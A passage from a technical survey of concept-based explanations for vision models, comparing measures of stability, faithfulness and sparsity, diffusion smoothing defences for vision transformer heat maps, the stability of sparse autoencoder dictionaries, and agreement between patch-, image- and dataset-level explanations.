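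The toy albatross shows what the third measure adds. Suppose two altered copies both receive θ′ = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0). For the first, the model's score falls from 2.5 to 2.2, which is what the new vector implies (4 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30). For the second, the score changes by only 0.01. The relative change of the explanation is 0.20 in both cases. Dividing it by the change in score gives 0.20 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 for the first copy and 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 for the second. The second value is much higher because the explanation changed by the same amount while the model's score hardly changed.

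That calculation uses the relative change of the whole vector. Agarwal and colleagues instead compute a percentage change for each entry, which works badly for concept vectors. The entry for grass is zero, so its percentage change is undefined. A concept that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and most entries in a sparse vector are tiny. The constant explainer still gets a perfect score, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. These measures penalise an explanation for changing more than the model does, but not for changing less.

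Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on tabular data about credit, bail and income, using 100 cases with 50 altered copies each. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures that take the model into account, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. They did not test images or transformers, so the ranking may be different for vision models.

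### Does stability cost faithfulness?

SmoothGrad's result suggests that averaging may make an explanation more stable by blurring what the model does. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that every explanation method must trade off faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity, and that the right balance depends on the task.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness even in a model with one input. Let the score be f(x) = max(0, x), where x is the contrast of a wing patch, measured from the point at which the model starts to respond. The slope of f is 1 at x = 0.01 and 0 at x = −0.01, so an explanation that reports the slope changes completely between two almost identical images. Both explanations are correct, because a tiny change in contrast affects the score in the first image but not in the second. Averaging the slope over a wide neighbourhood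 gives about 0.5 for both images, which is stable but misstates the effect of a tiny change in either one.

Yeh and colleagues reply that a moderate amount of smoothing can improve both properties. They measure faithfulness by infidelity, the average squared error when one uses the explanation φ to predict how the score responds to a random change I in the input:

infidelity = average of (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))².

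Suppose the changes are large, with I equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. At x = 0.01, the exact slope φ = 1 has an infidelity of 0.49, while the smoothed value φ = 0.5 has about 0.25. The exact slope is correct for one of the two changes but badly wrong for the other, because the score stops falling once x drops below zero. If the changes are smaller than 0.01, the exact slope makes no error and the smoothed value is worse.

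*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the same conclusion in general terms. The conflict is between accuracy at one point and average accuracy over a neighbourhood, and stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. A claim about whether smoothing harmed faithfulness therefore means little without the size of the changes used in the test.

Experiments with MeTFA, a smoothing method that combines random sampling with a statistical test, fit this account. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on the usual metrics, but raised faithfulness significantly on metrics designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests that the original explanations may have scored well on the usual metrics by picking up fragile features or artifacts.

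If the model relies on fragile features, though, an explanation that leaves them out makes the model look more reliable than it is. An engineer looking for such weaknesses needs the unsmoothed explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) defends robustness on different grounds, arguing that without it several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour, so requiring it should help to find the faithful ones. That seems reasonable for choosing among explanations that have already passed a faithfulness test. Robustness can't replace that test, because the most robust explainer of all is the constant one, which gives the same explanation for every input.

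### Denoised diffusion smoothing

Vision transformers give a practical reason to care about this, because an attacker can change their heat maps with alterations that a person barely notices. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, proposed a defence called denoised diffusion smoothing. They call a vision transformer faithful if two conditions hold for every input within a distance R of the original:

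1. The k patches with the most attention stay mostly the same. The overlap, the share of the original top k that is still in the top k, must be at least β.
2. The predicted class probabilities stay close to the original ones, with a divergence of at most γ.

If the albatross's two wing patches rank highest and an attack puts the sea patch in the top two in place of one of them, the overlap for k = 2 is 0.5. The second condition is necessary because the patches can keep their order while their values change. Hu and colleagues give the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), whose entries have the same ranking but could lead to different predictions.

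The method cleans the image before the transformer receives it:

1. Add random Gaussian noise of a chosen strength σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise gradually, expects that amount of noise. This is the step where σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, with αₜ taken from the diffusion model's noise schedule.
3. Scale the noisy image by √αₜ and let the diffusion model remove the noise.
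4. Run the vision transformer on the result and compute its heat map.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and average the heat maps.

The added noise masks the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then removes both. Because the method is random, how stable the explanation is across reruns depends on the number of repetitions.

Hu and colleagues tested it against projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to shift the pixels in small steps. It took ten steps, and no colour value could move by more than 8 of its 255 levels. They then compared the heat maps with outlines of the objects drawn by people. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated this on 4,276 ImageNet images with such outlines. These are the results for Transformer Attribution heat maps on a standard vision transformer:

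| Condition | Source | Pixel accuracy | Overlap with object (mIoU) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Kurek and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Attack | Hu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Attack, with smoothing | Hu and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Attack | Kurek and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Attack, with smoothing | Kurek and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

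Both studies found that smoothing helps. In the reproduction, it recovered more than half of what each measure had lost under attack. The absolute values agree less well. The original study reported a precision of 0.90 under attack, higher than the 0.86 that Kurek and colleagues measured without an attack. For GradCAM, a gradient-based heat map method, the overlap with the object was 0.58 in the original and 0.42 in the reproduction.

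Kurek and colleagues also noticed a regular pattern in the original table. Nearly every value for a second transformer, DeiT, is exactly 0.01 above the corresponding value for the standard one, and every value for a third, Swin, is exactly 0.02 above it. The values also change in equal steps from one method to the next, and only two cells break the pattern. Their own results were much less regular, and they could not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date, but Kurek and colleagues never received the newer version.

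Smoothing did not improve every kind of heat map. On DeiT, it raised the pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution from 0.68 to 0.79 but lowered that of raw attention from 0.66 to 0.60. Kurek and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods may benefit more.

Comparing heat maps with object outlines measures localisation, not faithfulness. An attack that changes the prediction has also changed what the model relies on, so a faithful heat map of the attacked image may have to highlight areas outside the object. Smoothing shifts the heat map back to the object by giving the transformer a cleaner image. The resulting heat map explains the transformer together with its denoiser, which is appropriate if both are in use. If only the transformer is in use, the heat map explains the prediction for the cleaned image instead of the one the transformer gave.

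Hu and colleagues also ran deletion tests under attack, which bear more directly on faithfulness. When they removed the most important pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 38.13 without the full method to 15.29 with it (lower is better). When they removed the least important pixels first, it rose from 48.58 to 63.23 (higher is better). Kurek and colleagues saw the same general trends on a sample of 4,000 images, although attack strength mattered less.

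The method has a mathematical guarantee that, with enough noise, both conditions hold within a calculable radius. Kurek and colleagues checked two of the theorems and could not confirm either as stated. One theorem needs a strict inequality. The proof of the other calculates the smallest divergence that keeps the top patches in place, but it needs the smallest divergence that displaces them. Kurek and colleagues offer corrected versions, but their final formula mistakenly sets an upper limit on the noise where their derivation requires a lower limit. They would also call the result a robust vision transformer rather than a faithful one, because the definition covers only stability.

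Computing time is a further obstacle. Hu and colleagues describe the method as fast, at about 0.32 seconds per denoising, but they also mention denoising an image as many as 100,000 times. At that speed, one image would take about nine hours. Kurek and colleagues used only two repetitions in their main experiments, yet the running time for Transformer Attribution rose from 57 minutes to just over 10 hours, and estimated emissions rose from 98 to 471 grams of carbon dioxide. Part of the slowdown came from code that processed one image at a time.

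### Do newly learned dictionaries agree?

Concept methods can introduce instability when they learn their dictionary, before they explain any image. Measuring this instability takes care because the order of the concepts is arbitrary. If a second training run finds the same four concepts in the order sea, wing, feather, grass, the albatross gets the vector (0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0). The relative change from the original is 0.58, even though the two explanations mean the same thing.

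To compare two concept dictionaries, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, match their concepts one to one so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means that two concepts point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. They trained sparse autoencoders four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. For TopK, a common type that keeps only the k strongest concepts for each activation, the score on DINOv2 was 0.54. As a first approximation, they interpret this as half of the concepts surviving and the other half being replaced. The average would also be 0.54 if every concept had shifted by about 57 degrees.

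Their remedy restricts where a concept can lie. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may place a concept anywhere in the space of activations, including far from any real activation. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, each concept is a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres computed from them:

D = WC.

The rows of C are fixed cluster centres. Training adjusts W, whose entries can't be negative and whose rows each sum to one. A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, lets each concept move a limited distance δ away from its weighted average of the centres.

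With 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.927 and explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for TopK. Two older matrix factorisation techniques were about as stable but explained only 67% and 55%. The archetypal concepts also did better on other tests. In one, the researchers made collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could detect each object. Accuracy on DINOv2 was 0.94 for the relaxed version and 0.81 for TopK.

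Fel and colleagues support the stability result with a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. For two runs on identical data A, with k concepts, it comes to

‖D − D′‖ ≤ 2√k ‖A‖.

The archetypal bound is too loose to explain the result. Any two dictionaries whose concept vectors have length one satisfy ‖D − D′‖ ≤ 2√k, however they were trained. If the activations also have length one, ‖A‖ is the square root of the number of activations, so with a million activations the archetypal bound is a thousand times larger than 2√k.

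In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability to a different cause in *Ablating Archetypes*. The published code starts W as an identity matrix, so each concept starts as one of the cluster centres. All runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The ordinary sparse autoencoders in the comparison started from different random dictionaries. The archetypal runs kept the starting dictionary fixed and varied the order of the training data, while two earlier studies of the problem had done the opposite.

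The objection depends on distinguishing agreement at the end of training from convergence during it. If two runs start in different places and reach the same dictionary, that is evidence that the data determine the concepts. Runs that start in the same place and barely move agree just as well at the end, but their agreement provides no such evidence. A dictionary that never changed during training would be perfectly stable, for the same reason the constant explainer is.

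Brzozowski and Chung tested convergence on activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders with 4,096 concepts and recorded the distance between the two dictionaries throughout training. This distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a concept and its nearest counterpart in the other run, averaged over all concepts.

- Ordinary TopK from random starts: the distance began high and fell to about 0.17.
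- Archetypal from the usual shared start: it stayed at about zero throughout.
- Archetypal from random starts: it fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35.

The archetypal runs moved towards each other more slowly than the ordinary ones, so the restriction hindered convergence in this experiment. The result comes from one layer of one language model, with a single group of settings and 50 million tokens of text. Longer training or other settings could change which runs converge faster.

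A separate experiment used DINOv2, with patch embeddings from photographs of rabbits. It measured only the distance at the end of training, after pairing the concepts one to one:

| Sparse autoencoder | Distance between runs | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Archetypal, shared start, restriction switched off | 0.068 | 0.570 |
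| Ordinary, started from the same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The last two rows match because switching off the restriction turns the archetypal version into an ordinary one with a shared start. The shared start alone produced close agreement, and adding the restriction reduced it. The experiment did not include archetypal runs from random starts, so it is still unclear whether the restriction helps or hinders convergence on a vision model. Brzozowski and Chung also leave open whether the restriction has benefits other than stability, and their experiments do not cover the collage results.

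Their second objection is that cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, so vectors that share a large common component look alike even if they differ in every other respect. If two unrelated concepts have perpendicular vectors of length 1, adding the same offset of length m, perpendicular to both, gives them a cosine similarity of m² / (1 + m²), which is 0.30 when m is 0.65. The cluster centres from DINOv2 had an average pairwise similarity of 0.298, which fell to −0.001 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

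Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their activations, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung did not find this step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, so stability scores computed with that code are probably too high. They applied the correction in their own experiments and still found the effect of the shared start.

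## Sparsity and the total number of concepts

Even a dictionary that is identical across training runs can be of little use if each explanation lists hundreds of its concepts. Two of the five criteria concern the number of concepts. Sparsity applies to a single explanation and parsimony to the whole dictionary.

### Three measures of sparsity

Wang and colleagues define sparsity as the share of entries in the concept vector that are close to zero:

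sparsity = (number of concepts k with |θₖ| < ε) / K.

θ is scaled so that its entries sum to 1, which makes the average entry 1/K, where K is the total number of concepts. The threshold ε is set to 0.1/K, so a concept counts as near zero if it has less than a tenth of the average strength. In the toy albatross example, θ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and K = 4, so the threshold is 0.025. Only grass falls below it, so the sparsity is 1/4 = 0.25.

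With a threshold just above 0.25, feather and sea would also count as near zero and the sparsity would be 0.75. Sparsity also depends on how the scores are scaled. In the vector (0.50, 0.25, 0.23, 0.02), the last entry is below a threshold of 0.025, but dividing all entries by the largest one raises it to 0.04, and the sparsity drops from 0.25 to 0. LIME and SHAP can also produce negative scores, which can cancel positive ones in the sum. The scores (2, 1, −2.9, 0.01) sum to only 0.11, so dividing by that sum turns the negligible last entry into 0.09. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this.

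A simpler measure is the number of active concepts, those at or above the threshold. The albatross has three. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, needs no threshold and doesn't depend on scale. With the entries sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − K − 1) θᵢ / (K Σᵢ θᵢ).

It is 0 if all concepts are equally strong and approaches 1 if one concept out of many has all the strength. For the albatross, it is (−3 × 0 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.50) / 4 = 0.375.

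| Concept vector | Share near zero | Gini index | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 |
| The same, plus 96 concepts with strength 0 | 0.97 | 0.975 | 3 |
| (0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 0 | 0.66 | 4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only the Gini index separates the last two vectors, although one concept dominates the first of them. The count is the only measure that ignores the 96 unused concepts. They make the explanation no shorter for a reader, but they raise the other two scores almost to the maximum. (The sparseness of a heat map depends on its resolution in a similar way.)

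This affects the comparison in the 2024 paper, where PACE has 100 concepts and methods such as LIME have 768 entries, one for each dimension of the embedding. On photographs of flowers, LIME has the better sparsity, 0.54 against 0.48, but it still has about 353 active entries per image, compared with 52 for PACE.

None of the three measures accounts for how much the model relies on a concept. Suppose a dictionary has 10 concepts, so that the threshold is 0.01, and the bird's bill fills one of 196 patches. The bill then has a strength of about 0.005 and counts as near zero, even if the model would give a different answer without it.

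### A sparse explanation from a redundant dictionary

Wang and colleagues use two small examples to show that sparsity and parsimony do not always occur together. In one, three images have the concept vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each explanation is as sparse as possible, but the dictionary has a fourth concept whose centre is the average of the other three. No image uses this concept, so the dictionary is not parsimonious.

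The other example has three concepts and the vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). No concept is redundant, and the paper calls this dictionary parsimonious but the vectors not sparse. Their sparsity under the paper's formula is 1/3, which is higher than that of the toy albatross, so "not sparse" can only mean less sparse than the vectors in the first example.

Improving one of the two scores can even worsen the other. Deleting the redundant concept from the first example improves parsimony but lowers the sparsity of every vector from 0.75 to 0.67, although each explanation still has exactly one active concept. Anyone who compares dictionaries of different sizes should therefore also report the number of active concepts.

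A dictionary can also be too small. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) tests several vocabulary sizes for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With 250 concepts, the explanations led to the same top class as CLIP for 69% of images. This rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 93% with all 4,751. The version of CLIP tested uses a convolutional network, so the numbers may differ for a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues chose K = 100 for PACE because smaller values missed important concepts and larger ones produced redundant concepts.

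Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing the dictionary size. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that small changes in sparsity or dictionary size can give a sparse autoencoder very different concepts with a similar error. They therefore test how well the autoencoder's concepts can be combined to match concepts that people defined in advance, and find that the match is best at an intermediate level of parsimony.

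### How many concepts people can use

The argument for short explanations is that readers can take in only a limited amount of information. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, cite research on working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this limit directly with 125 people recruited online.

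Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms, with a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph. The interface computed a score for each of four classes from the ticks, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
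|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest from the participant's ticks matched the model's prediction. The study used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the right class, so every error in these groups came from a wrong tick. With longer lists, participants took more time and recognised a smaller share of the concepts, but accuracy hardly changed.

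Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each would match the model. Sixteen was the most popular choice, with 33%, followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts, a limit that comes mainly from participants' preferences. They note that a developer looking for faults in a model may accept a longer list.

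Accuracy with 8 concepts was only 1.2 points higher than with 32, while individual participants varied by more than 20 points. Later work sometimes overstates this difference. For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that most of its explanations have eight concepts or fewer, and describes this range as best for human accuracy.

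Newer user studies test explanation length outside vision. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared justifications for a meeting schedule. They tended to favour one that cited two preferences over one that cited three, and favoured it much more strongly over one that cited four. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) compared ways of simplifying irrelevant detail. The choice clearly affected answer time (p = 0.001), but its effect on accuracy was borderline (p = 0.049). So far, there is better evidence that longer explanations slow people down and annoy them than that they lead people to wrong answers.

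By this standard, PACE's vectors are still long. Its sparsity of 0.63 on photographs of birds means that 37 concepts are active per image. On flowers, 52 are active. A person would also have to name these concepts, whereas the participants in the 2022 study were given the names.

### Decisions that rest on many weak cues

Showing the reader only the top few concepts can misdescribe the model. Suppose a second model also gives the albatross photograph a score of 2.5, but 50 concepts each contribute 0.05. Any five of them contribute a tenth of the score, so an explanation that names five concepts, though easy to read, is false if it implies that those five determined the answer.

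The usual reply is to state how much of the prediction the top k concepts recover:

R(k) = score from the k largest contributions / full score.

For the original toy model, "wing" alone gives an R(1) of 80%, and adding "feather" brings R(2) to 100%. For the second model, R(5) is 10%, and it takes 40 concepts to reach 80%. From these percentages, a reader can tell that the short list is nearly complete for the first model but not for the second. The ranking has to use contributions, because ranking by strength would tie "sea" with "feather".

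How well concepts recover a model's output also depends on whether "recover" means matching its top class or its full output. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven concept methods with five concepts per class. They predicted the model's output from a weighted sum of the concept scores, since this is roughly the calculation a reader would do in their head. On a convolutional network, a sparse autoencoder recovered the top class for 99.2% of images, but matching the model's full output would have required moving an average of 19.5% of the probability between classes. For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the same method was off by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja judged none of the seven methods faithful. Adding more concepts helped some methods until they levelled off, while others hardly improved or got worse.

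Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, let the decision determine the length. They look for a set of concepts that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values between 0 and 1 all other concepts take, and from which no concept can go without breaking the guarantee. For a linear score, one checks this by giving every concept outside the set S its worst value. The margin over a rival class is then

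Γ(S) = δ + Σ_{q in S} θ_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q),

where Δ_q is the concept's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and δ is the difference between their constant terms. The set is sufficient if Γ(S) is positive for every rival.

Suppose the only class competing with "albatross" is "gull", with a fixed score of 0.4. Wing alone is sufficient, with a margin of 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, and so is feather alone, with a margin of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The search starts from all concepts and removes them one by one. Hoarau and colleagues note that the result depends on the order. If the search removes wing first, the explanation is "feather", which supplies only a fifth of the score. One of their rules removes the smallest contributions first, which would keep wing.

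The model with 50 weak cues needs nine concepts to beat the gull at 0.4, but 41 to beat a rival at 2.0. A close decision like this has no short, sufficient explanation. The strict guarantee requires concept values with fixed limits, which many trained networks don't have. For those networks, Hoarau and colleagues suggest weaker, statistical guarantees.

### What a vision transformer's prediction needs

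A 2026 experiment gives a curve for a real vision transformer, the ViT-B/16 image encoder of CLIP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, replaced its activations near the end of the network with reconstructions from a limited number of concepts. CLIP then classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the result with the names of the classes. They compared their own sparse autoencoder, which adjusts the number of active concepts to each input, with an ordinary one that uses ReLU:

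| Concepts kept per class | Accuracy, new autoencoder | Share of its full accuracy | Accuracy, ReLU autoencoder | Share of its full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.93% | 17% | 3.12% | 5% |
| 5 | 33.47% | 51% | 15.83% | 25% |
| 10 | 42.13% | 65% | 22.17% | 35% |
| 50 | 59.95% | 92% | 34.87% | 55% |
| All 49,152 | 65.09% | 100% | 63.67% | 100% |

Ten concepts are few enough for people to handle, and with the new autoencoder they keep about two thirds of the accuracy. Fifty keep nearly all of it, whereas 50 concepts from the ReLU version keep only about half. The model is the same and the full dictionaries perform almost equally well, so whether a prediction seems to rest on many weak cues or a few strong ones depends partly on the dictionary.

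The curve is only a rough guide to individual explanations. It measures accuracy against the true labels rather than agreement with CLIP's own predictions, and it uses the concepts most often active for a class rather than those that mattered most for a particular image. If each test image gets the list for its true class, the list itself contains information about the correct label.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids these problems by measuring how much of the model's class score the most important concepts recover for each image. It keeps the top k concepts in every layer and averages the recovered share over many values of k. For a standard ViT-B/16, the average was 94.1% with concepts from sparse autoencoders and 61.4% with single neurons. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the concepts recovered 85.1% and 82.3%. But k ranges from zero to all the concepts,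 so a high average doesn't show how much a few concepts would recover, such as the three per layer in the paper's diagrams.

The number of concepts needed also changes with depth. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, an average of 16 active concepts reconstructed the class token almost perfectly after block 3 of a vision transformer, and 31 did so after block 5. After block 11, 128 active concepts explained 99.3% of the variance, and doubling the number raised this only to 99.5%. The shorter lists in the early blocks don't indicate a better explanation, since the class token has probably gathered little information about the image at that depth.

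## Agreement between patch, image and dataset explanations

A short list of concepts for one photograph omits where they appear and whether the model uses them on other photographs. Explanations at other levels provide this information. A patch explanation describes what one patch contributes, an image explanation describes why the model gave an image its label, and a dataset explanation describes what the model relies on across many images.

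Wang and colleagues' criterion of multi-level structure requires explanations at the patch, image and dataset levels. A method must produce a centre and a spread for every concept in the dataset, and a concept vector for every image and every patch. Their results give numbers for faithfulness, stability and sparsity, but rate multi-level structure only as "No", "Partial" or "Full". Because the definition does not require the three levels to agree, a method could be rated "Full" even if its explanations at each level were unrelated.

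Agreement between the levels comes down to three conditions that one can test:

- Aggregation: the image explanation follows from the patch explanations by a stated rule. The test is to apply the rule and compare the results.
- Shared meaning: a concept stands for the same thing in every image. The test compares the image content behind the concept from one image to the next.
- Accurate summary: a claim about the dataset matches the individual explanations it summarises. The test goes back to those explanations and counts or averages them.

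### How the weighting decides the leading concept

In the toy albatross photograph, each patch shows a single concept. The patch explanations are (1, 0, 0, 0) for both wing patches, (0, 1, 0, 0) for the feather patch and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the sea patch. A common aggregation rule is a weighted sum,

θ = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ,

where φⱼ is the concept vector of patch j and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Equal weights of 0.25 give the familiar (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0). Now suppose that the class token's attention to the four patches is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With these as weights, wing gets 0.1 + 0.1 and the vector becomes (0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 0).

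The leading concept has changed from wing to sea, although every patch explanation is the same as before. The relative change between the two vectors is 0.76, almost four times the 0.20 that came from brightening the photograph. Other rules give other answers:

| Rule | wing, feather, sea, grass | Leading concept |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | wing |
| Attention weights | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 0 | sea |
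| Highest strength in any patch | 1, 1, 1, 0 | three-way tie |
| Contribution to the class score | 2.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | wing |

All four rules satisfy the aggregation condition if the method specifies which one it uses, but they measure different things. Equal weights measure how much of the image shows a concept, and attention weights measure where the class token attends. Attention is an imperfect guide to influence because the class token receives each patch's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a patch with a weight of 0.6 adds little if its value vector is close to zero. Only the rule in the last row explains the label, and applying it requires knowing how the model uses each concept. PACE weights patches by attention in the image vector but predicts the label from an equal-weight average, so the two could rank different concepts first.

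### Methods that start from the class, the score or the patch

Two heat maps of cats might both highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other, and a reader still couldn't tell how important ears are for "cat" in general. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave this as a reason to measure concepts over whole classes. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

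1. A person collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. Some of their experiments used only 30 concept images.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the network's activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept's vector v.
3. For each image x of a class, one computes how fast the class score h rises when the activations f(x) move in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
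4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Training on random images also produces a vector, so the procedure repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random images each time. It keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each photograph's sensitivity, not its size. Suppose moving towards "sea" raises the albatross score at a rate of 0.01 in nine photographs and lowers it at a rate of 5 in the tenth. The TCAV score is 0.9, while the average sensitivity is −0.49. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead. A model can also be sensitive to a concept that isn't visible in the photograph. The toy model's score is 4 · wing + 2 · feather, so its sensitivity to wing is 4 in every photograph, even one of a swimming albatross whose wings are hidden.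 TCAV would give wing a score of 1.0, which summarises the sensitivities accurately but doesn't mean that wings explain the label of every image in the class.

TCAV does not produce patch-level explanations because it flattens a layer's whole grid of activations into one vector. On a vision transformer, it also has to use the class token or an earlier layer, because the gradient of the class score with respect to the final patch embeddings is zero.

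Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from the score of a single image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network. If unit i supplies zᵢⱼ of the total input zⱼ of unit j, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance:

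Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

CRP treats each channel of a layer as a concept and lets relevance through only one channel at a time, which produces a separate heat map for each concept. The sum of a map's values is the concept's contribution. In the toy example, the ordinary heat map (1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0) splits into (1.0, 1.0, 0, 0) for wing and (0, 0, 0.5, 0) for feather, so the patch scores and the concept scores both add up to 2.5. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, CRP separated a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from "dots" on the body, which contributed most. The sums guarantee aggregation, but the conservation test showed that scores can add up exactly and still credit the wrong patch.

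To explain a channel at the dataset level, Achtibat and colleagues show the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction, because the model doesn't always use a channel in the images that activate it most strongly. Since these images are chosen for high relevance, they can't show how the channel behaves in a typical image. Combining maps with examples did help people in a user study, where participants had to tell from an explanation whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With CRP they were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% when it had not, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for GradCAM, the next best method. But they rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

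PatchSAE computes its image, class and dataset explanations from patch activations. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 concepts on the next-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder. A concept counts as active in a patch if its strength is above a small threshold. Its image-level value is the number of patches where it is active, and its class and dataset values are sums of these counts. The toy albatross gets (2, 1, 1, 0), and a second identical photograph would make the class total (4, 2, 2, 0).

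| Method | Patches or pixels | Image | Class or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | – | sensitivity of the class score to a concept | share of images with positive sensitivity |
| CRP | one heat map per concept | contribution of each concept to the score | images in which the concept contributed most |
| PatchSAE | strength of each concept in each patch | number of patches with the concept | sum of the image counts |

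In PatchSAE, each level is a sum of the one below, so the levels agree by construction on how often a concept occurs. Lim and colleagues tested whether this frequency also shows what the model relies on, by replacing CLIP's activations with reconstructions from selected concepts. ImageNet accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with all concepts and 0.1% with none. Removing each class's most frequent concepts reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of the whole dataset's most frequent concepts had hardly more effect than removing random ones, until the number became large, probably because concepts common to all classes do little to separate them.

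The same study contains an even clearer case of concept counts failing to explain labels. MaPLe adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few trained tokens to its image and text encoders, without changing the original weights. On photographs of flowers, it raised accuracy on the classes it was trained on from 56.3% to 88.1%. On average, 10.8 concepts per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active because of it. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from new connections between existing concepts and classes. The original and adapted models therefore have nearly the same concept counts for a flower but often give it different labels. Satellite images were a partial exception, with 4.1 newly active concepts per class.

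### Whether a concept means the same in every image

Aggregation and counting both assume that concept 12 is the same in every photograph. Achtibat and colleagues found a difficult case for this assumption in VGG-16, a convolutional network whose filter 361 responds to thin white strokes. In ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers, these strokes belong to watermarks, which the network had learned to use as evidence for those classes. In other photographs, the same filter detects pumas' whiskers and spider webs.

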